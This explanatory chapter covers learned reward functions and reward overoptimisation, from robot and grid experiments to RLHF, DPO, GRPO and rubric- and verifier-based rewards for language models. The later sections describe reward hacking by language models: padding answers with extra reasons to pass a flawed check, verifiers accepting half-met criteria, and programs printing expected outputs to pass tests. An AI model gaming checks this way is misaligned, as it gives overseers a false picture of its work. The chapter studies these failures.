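A reward model can seem good because the policy trained alongside it does well, yet fail when it is frozen and used to train a new policy from scratch. AIRL's rewards failed this retraining test in a maze (section 8), as did learned rewards for three Atari games (section 7). In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes such failures more or less severe. They call the policy trained alongside the reward model the sampler, because its rollouts supply the clips that people or scripts compare.

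### Better samplers, worse retrained policies

The main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its ground-truth reward is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for forceful actions, which is simple for a network to learn. Each reward model trained on 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step segments, 40 in each of 50 rounds. SAC trained the sampler and relabelled the rewards of its stored steps after every round, as PEBBLE does (section 4).

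McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total (20,000 to 160,000 per round), and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new SAC policies on each frozen reward, for a total of 50 retrained policies.

Longer training improved the samplers but made the retrained policies worse, so judging the rewards by the samplers' performance would have meant choosing the setting with the worst rewards.

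The mix of clips in the comparisons may explain this. A sampler that trains for 160,000 steps per round soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. If it learns to run in five rounds, only 200 of the 2,000 comparisons show it learning, compared with 1,600 if a slower sampler takes 40 rounds. McKinney and colleagues found that clips from an 8-million-step run were concentrated at high rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range more evenly. They suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good running learns little about how to reward the progress from stumbling to running, which a new policy has to make first.

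This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would add clips of poor running to the data from the long runs and check whether the retrained policies improve. In a small grid task, by contrast, longer sampler training did not make the retrained policies noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in a task this simple the sampler either finds the best policy in every round or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

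### False rewards in the other room

Another grid task shows more clearly how a frozen reward can mislead a new policy. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20 × 20 grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. The sampler learns to stay inside, so the comparisons contain few steps from the outside room. These few steps barely constrain the reward model's outputs there, and some are higher than any reward inside.

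New comparisons can correct such errors during reward learning (section 7), but not once the reward is frozen. In this task, McKinney and colleagues computed the new policy directly instead of training it by trial and error, and this method was sure to find any false reward worth moving to.

With a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and got close to zero return. When the reward was the average of five networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so a test of the samplers alone would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

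Averaging helps because the networks' predictions differ. Suppose the best real reward is 10, and each network's predictions for 200 unvisited cells have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. If the predictions are independent and normally distributed, a single network has a 99% chance of predicting a reward above 10 for at least one of these cells. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 5/√5 ≈ 2.2, and the chance falls below 0.1%.

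Real networks trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so the benefit of an ensemble will usually be smaller. The HalfCheetah experiments used a single network, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures.

### When a good sampler is enough

One could keep the sampler and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this if the policy only has to work passably in the environment where it was trained, though they would call the method policy learning, not reward learning. I think their view is fair for tasks like the backflip in section 3, where the experimenters wanted one robot to do one trick.

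It is not enough for someone who wants to reuse the reward, perhaps with a better learning algorithm, a larger policy network or a different robot. The sampler is also at some risk if it keeps training after the last comparison, because it is then optimising a frozen reward too, although it starts from much better behaviour than a new policy does.

### Accurate predictions and failed tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a fixed dataset with a wide range of behaviour and still got rewards that produced bad policies, so narrow data from a sampler cannot explain every failure. "Causal confusion" means a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data.

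The 324 training rollouts came from an expert policy with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Every pair of these rollouts, 52,326 in all, was compared using the true reward. The reward models were tested on pairs from 60 other rollouts. New policies were then trained for a million steps, with SAC on Reacher and with PPO on two tasks in which a robot arm feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

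| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return of first policy | Learned return of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In the last two columns, the "first policy" is the one trained on the learned reward. It has the higher learned return on every task, so policy training successfully optimized the learned reward, and the problem was in the reward model.

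In most Feeding rollouts, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward the further the spoon moved in that direction, instead of giving the most when the spoon was at the mouth. Both rules reward moving the spoon toward the mouth, but the learned one also rewards moving it past the mouth and behind the person's head.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. Suppose this weight is 0.01 and speeds in the data go up to 5. Speed then adds at most 0.05 to the reward per step, too little to affect many comparisons. An arm spinning at a speed of 200 gets an extra 2 on every step, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

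Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policies. It didn't help in Feeding, because the distance between the spoon and the mouth affects the true reward and the model had learned the wrong rule for it. Removing too many inputs can also do harm. In a separate Feeding experiment, the success rate was 97.3% when the reward model's inputs included the food's location and 4.0% when they didn't. Without it, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without the food's location, so only the reward model needed it.

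More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with 52,326, but made almost no difference to itch scratching. Wrong labels made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. This harm was also hard to detect with EPIC (section 8). On the data used to train the Feeding reward models, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than the one trained on perfect labels (0.165). On the steps that policies took during reinforcement learning, the noisy-label model was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

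The result was different in HalfCheetah, where the reward was learned from 52,326 comparisons. Under this learned reward, the policy trained on the true reward correctly had a much higher return than the policy trained on the learned reward, 816 against 191. The learned reward was therefore reasonable, but the policy learner had failed to optimise it. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of HalfCheetah's true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The result also fits the idea that the rewards of McKinney and colleagues suffered from narrow data, since the comparisons here covered everything from expert to random behaviour. However, there were also 26 times as many comparisons, which could also explain the difference.

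New comparisons during training can help correct such errors, but not reliably. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added ten rollouts from the latest policy to the data in each of 50 rounds, compared them with each other and with the original rollouts, and continued training both networks, but the policies still did badly. In the Atari experiments in section 7, by contrast, continued comparisons prevented lasting exploitation.

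### Why a small error can cause a large regret

A learned reward that is accurate everywhere guarantees a good policy. If its error is at most e on every step, a policy's return under the learned reward differs from its true return by at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ). At worst, the learned reward overestimates the chosen policy's return by this amount and underestimates the best policy's return by the same amount, so the regret is at most 2e / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.02, this bound is 4.

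Training and test losses measure the average error on the data, not the largest error on any possible step. A model that is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 steps and 20 too high on the other one also has an average error of 0.02. But if a policy can repeat that one step forever, its learned return is 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 too high, and choosing that policy could lower the true return by almost as much.

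The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues accounts for this with the factor K from section 8, which grows as the steps a policy takes become rarer in the data. *STARC* (2023), a later paper on comparing rewards, points out a further weakness, which is that a small EPIC distance does not limit how much return the agent loses relative to how much it could have gained. According to *STARC*, this relative loss is what matters in practice.

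For example, suppose a sailor receives a reward of 100 whenever the wind blows, which is half the time, and 1 for choosing the correct sail. A learned reward that gives the correct reward for wind but gives 1 for the wrong sail instead of the correct one is only about 0.01 from the true reward in EPIC distance. A policy trained on it chooses the wrong sail and gets none of the true reward that depends on the sailor's choices.

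Collecting more comparisons does not always help either. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with answers that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They proved that the fitted weights approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, but they measured distance in a way that discounts differences the comparisons rarely test. They also proved that in one problem with four actions, choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

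As a simplified example, suppose people compare actions A and B a million times but almost never judge C. The reward model will estimate the difference between A and B very precisely, but its value for C will still be a guess. If that guess is too high, the policy may choose C.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a pessimistic policy, which picks the action whose estimated reward is highest after subtracting its uncertainty. If A has an estimated reward of 1 ± 0.1 and C has 3 ± 4, their pessimistic values are 0.9 and −1, so the policy picks A. In the four-action problem, the bound on this policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In general, the guarantee is only useful if the comparisons cover the best policy's behaviour well.

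The exploration methods in section 9 instead added a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. That makes sense while people are still answering questions, because a visit to an uncertain state can produce a useful comparison. Once the reward is frozen, penalizing uncertainty makes sense, because such visits can only expose the policy to errors that nobody will correct.

Pessimism is harder to apply to neural networks, whose uncertainty has to be approximated. Tien and colleagues tried a related idea. They trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from a trained policy's steps, then penalised new policies for steps unlike the training data. The new policies did even worse, apparently because they could exploit both the classifier's errors and the reward model's.

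### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, got much better results from retraining. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a reward that a person has written and learns a correction to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between its rollouts and those of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few human demonstrations. It then updates g with the Bradley-Terry loss and two penalties. One discourages changes to rollouts that the written reward already ranks correctly. The other discourages raising the reward of the better rollout in pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. If the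 written reward gives a bad rollout 10 and a good one 6, PBRR tends to lower the 10 instead of raising the 6. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the written reward is wrong in some other way.

PBRR was tested with synthetic preferences on four tasks whose written rewards were known to lead to unwanted behaviour. In the traffic task, for instance, the written reward was the average speed of the vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that no one could merge and slow the traffic down. PBRR matched or beat every other method, including those that learned a reward from scratch, on all four tasks.

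Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new PPO policies from scratch on the repaired rewards in three of the tasks: controlling traffic, setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The new policies were near-optimal in all three. A written reward may help because it gives sensible values even to some states that no comparison covers. But the researchers did not train new policies on the rewards that other methods had learned from scratch, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the repair.

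When the new policies were trained for much longer than the policies in the repair process, performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. A reward can therefore pass an ordinary retraining test and still fail when the policy is trained for longer.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in small environments that they could solve exactly. They blended a true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, then optimised the blend more and more strongly. In 19.3% of cases, the true return rose at first and then fell. Early optimisation of an imperfect reward often improves the true return too, but once the policy can no longer improve both, further gains on the imperfect reward may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues derived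 an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest the simpler rule of training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair were trained for. This is easy to follow because it doesn't require the hidden reward. But a stronger learning algorithm might reach the harmful stage in fewer steps, and being able to use a stronger algorithm is one of the main reasons to keep a learned reward.

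## Language models and the substitute for a ground-truth reward

When a language model writes a bedtime story or explains a tax form, there is no known reward, so experimenters cannot hide one as they did in section 1. To measure how well a learned reward works on these tasks, researchers need a substitute for the ground truth, often a second, larger reward model.

Text generation fits easily into the terms of reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, and it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the user's prompt plus everything written so far. A finished answer is a rollout. As *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out, the environment only adds each token to the text, so its rules are known and involve no chance. The reward model usually gives one score to the whole answer.

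### How InstructGPT learned from people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts by learning a reward from people's comparisons of summaries and optimising it with PPO. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same approach for instructions in general. They hired 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

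1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers, which is behavioural cloning. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. PPO trained the SFT model to maximise the reward model's output on 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

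Steps 2 and 3 can alternate, as in the 2017 experiments, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used outputs from models trained only with supervised learning.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. Direct human grades like these are reliable but too expensive to collect at every stage of training for dozens of reward models.

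### A penalty for drifting

A reward model that has mostly seen answers from the SFT model is less reliable on text unlike those answers. PPO's clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, but many small updates can still take it a long way. The objective therefore usually includes a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give the most common form, in which training maximises

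average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model, π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers, and is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty in effect subtracts β times this logarithm from each answer's reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model gave the answer "A sponge" a score of 0.23 and a sentence about tornadoes a score of 0.90. To work through an example, suppose the starting model gives only these two answers, the sponge 90% of the time and the tornado sentence 10%, and β is 0.2.

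If training moves the policy to 50% for each answer, the tornado is worth 0.90 − 0.2 × log(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.58 after the penalty. The sponge has become less likely, so its logarithm is negative and its value rises to 0.23 − 0.2 × log(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.35. The tornado is still worth more, so the policy keeps moving towards it. When the tornado's probability reaches 76%, both answers are worth 0.49 and the policy stops changing. With a β of 1, the tornado's probability would stop at 18%.

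In general, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). This resembles the maximum entropy formula from section 5, but it starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of weighting all answers equally.

### A large reward model plays the ground truth

The reward model clearly got the riddle wrong. To find out how much such errors matter on average, Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured its gold score throughout.

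They optimised with PPO, in most runs without the drift penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The table shows some of the answers it picked for the riddle.

| Answers generated | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
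| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the set of answers grows, because the best answer in a larger set is at least as good by that score. The gold score varies erratically on a single prompt, and in this example the pothole answer scores highest. A clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts, where the gold score first rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues call the fall "overoptimization".

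### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to 0. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R closely followed

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b log d) for PPO

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back to 0 at twice that distance. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5. Halving b moves the peak out to d = 5 and doubles its height.

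For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, reaching d = 2.5 takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and d = 5 takes about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore needs an impractical amount of computing power long before the worst damage can occur. PPO doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula must be wrong very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

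The two coefficients correspond to different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, some of the optimisation selects outputs whose noise happens to be high. When the noise and the gold score are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises by only half of any gain in the proxy score. This kind of error lowers a, but it cannot make the gold score fall.

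The fall comes from b, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers are always better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then lengthens the answers past the point where length helps. This is the same failure as the spinning robot arm in section 10.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

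With the drift penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy score at a given distance, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only kept the policy from going as far, which ending training early would also do. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

They also used the PPO formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy as the policy changes. If a and b stay the same, splitting the distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would raise it from 3.4 to 4.8. This gain is calculated, not measured, but it agrees with the Atari results in section 7, where lasting exploitation appeared only with frozen rewards.

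### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and tests it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this rule, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 gives about three quarters of the gain of doubling it from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new comparisons.

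They also proved, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy drift further cannot raise the limit, and it risks overoptimisation.

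The fit was very good for the smallest proxies, but a plain log M fitted almost equally well. The rule also describes the peak of each curve, and finding the peak requires the gold score. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so the rule remains untested for PPO.

### DPO: preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. If the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / β), we can solve for the reward:

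r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

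Suppose a person prefers the sponge to the tornado. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy later gives each answer a probability of 50%, with β still at 0.2, the implied rewards are −0.12 for the sponge and 0.32 for the tornado, and the loss is 0.94. Training reduces the loss by making the sponge more likely.

According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO needs less computing and engineering than PPO and runs faster. But DPO learns from a fixed set of answers that may have come from other models, while PPO learns from answers the current policy has just written. Zeng and colleagues say that this mismatch between DPO's training data and the current policy can make DPO-style training unstable.

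Online DPO reduces the mismatch by sampling two new answers from the current policy and having a judge, usually another model, pick the better one. But the policy can exploit the judge's errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's. According to the review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also occurs with DPO and can begin during the first pass through the data.

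In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied generative reward models using online DPO on creative writing. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, was right on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some of these smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

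The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight settings, the policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating. In the main setting, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end, while a policy trained with a language model that had no special training as a judge ended at 542. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than the finished one with 82.3%. This agrees with the robot experiments in section 10, where accurate predictions on test pairs did not guarantee a useful reward.

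The comparison between the two types of judge is less certain. The gold judge also answers at once, so it may favor the same stories as the judges that do so. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the judges that answered at once in 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance. In the main setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line, and a human reader would probably not have rated that collection so highly.

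### Why many projects now use GRPO

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), PPO became the standard method in early systems because it could use a learned reward while keeping the policy from changing too fast. But for language models, PPO's value network adds a lot of memory and computation because it is usually about as large as the policy, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes.

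Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates the advantage of each from the group:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average of the other answers' rewards and does not divide, which gives the first answer 1 and the others −0.33.

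GRPO also avoids the problem described in section 4, where the value network lagged behind a changing reward model. All the answers in a group are scored by the same version of the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels changes of scale. But if all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) covers agents that search for information over many steps. Most recent papers in that field used GRPO, and a second group used PPO. Direct comparisons generally found that GRPO needed fewer updates, while PPO was more stable on long tasks with noisy rewards, and the final results were often similar. *Agent-R1* (2025) compared the algorithms on school maths problems and found instead that PPO fluctuated more, while GRPO and RLOO reached the highest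 accuracy late in training. These results therefore favour GRPO more for needing less computation than for producing better policies.

### When software can check the answer

Maths problems and programming tasks have a ground truth. Software can compare a final answer with the correct one or run a program through a set of tests, so the reward need not be learned from people. The check may still be incomplete, since a program that just prints the expected outputs can pass its tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours incorrect answers that a pass-or-fail check accepts over correct answers that earn the same reward.

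For open questions, some developers write a list of criteria for each prompt (a rubric) and have a language model (the verifier) decide which ones an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train policies on rubric-based rewards for medical and science questions. They used a panel of three stronger models from different companies as the substitute for the ground truth.

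With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met were checked against the panel's judgments. On medical questions, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was accepting an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion.

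A better verifier did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who rated without it preferred the model from before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Gao and colleagues had warned of this kind of gap between the labels and what people want, which they could not measure with their gold model.

In all of these experiments, the substitute is a fallible model, so part of the measured decline could come from its errors. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this with a task that has an exact answer. A model decides whether a set of access rules permits a request and gives its reasons. There are 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to list every minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision. Arunkumar V trained the model on a flawed check that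 tested only whether the reasons were sufficient. The score on this check ended at 0.940, while the true measure fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the model padded its answers with extra reasons. The test covered only 96 episodes, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Learning from demonstrations alone

Supervised fine-tuning uses only demonstrations, but models trained this way usually do worse than models that also go through reward learning and reinforcement learning, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Zeng and colleagues tested whether the second stage needs preferences at all. Their method alternates between two steps:

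1. Sample answers from the current policy, pair each with the demonstration for the same prompt, label the demonstration as better, and fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Train the policy on the updated reward model, with a drift penalty.

This resembles the adversarial methods of section 6 and the automatic labels of section 7.

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned from 10,000 demonstration summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's in 24% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, and in 33% after several rounds of reward learning. The reward model also became better at predicting human preferences that were not in its training data.

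The large model had learned from human preferences, so the demonstrations indirectly contained some information about those preferences. It also had nearly seven times as many parameters. We therefore can't tell from the 33% how demonstrations compare with preferences for a model of the same size.

The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and demonstration dialogues. Zeng and colleagues compared their method with SPIN, which also pairs demonstrations with the model's own answers but uses a DPO-style loss instead of a separate reward model. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10, and RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

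| Method | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, first round | 6.16 | 43.8% |
| SPIN, second round | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| Learned reward, first round | 6.33 | 68.5% |
| Learned reward, second round | 6.60 | 69.8% |

The separate reward model made training more stable, at least over two rounds. But its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. A reward model can learn from demonstrations only where the expert's answers differ from the policy's, and these dialogues may have contained few differences that mattered for safety. Zeng and colleagues did not train the same model on human preferences, so this experiment does not show how demonstrations compare with preferences either.

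In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) also learn a reward by separating demonstrations from the policy's answers, but their reward uses only a small set of features of each answer. They report improvements with and without a supervised stage first. People can see what such a reward favours, which is hard with a large neural network. However, someone has to choose the features, as with the taxi routes in section 5.
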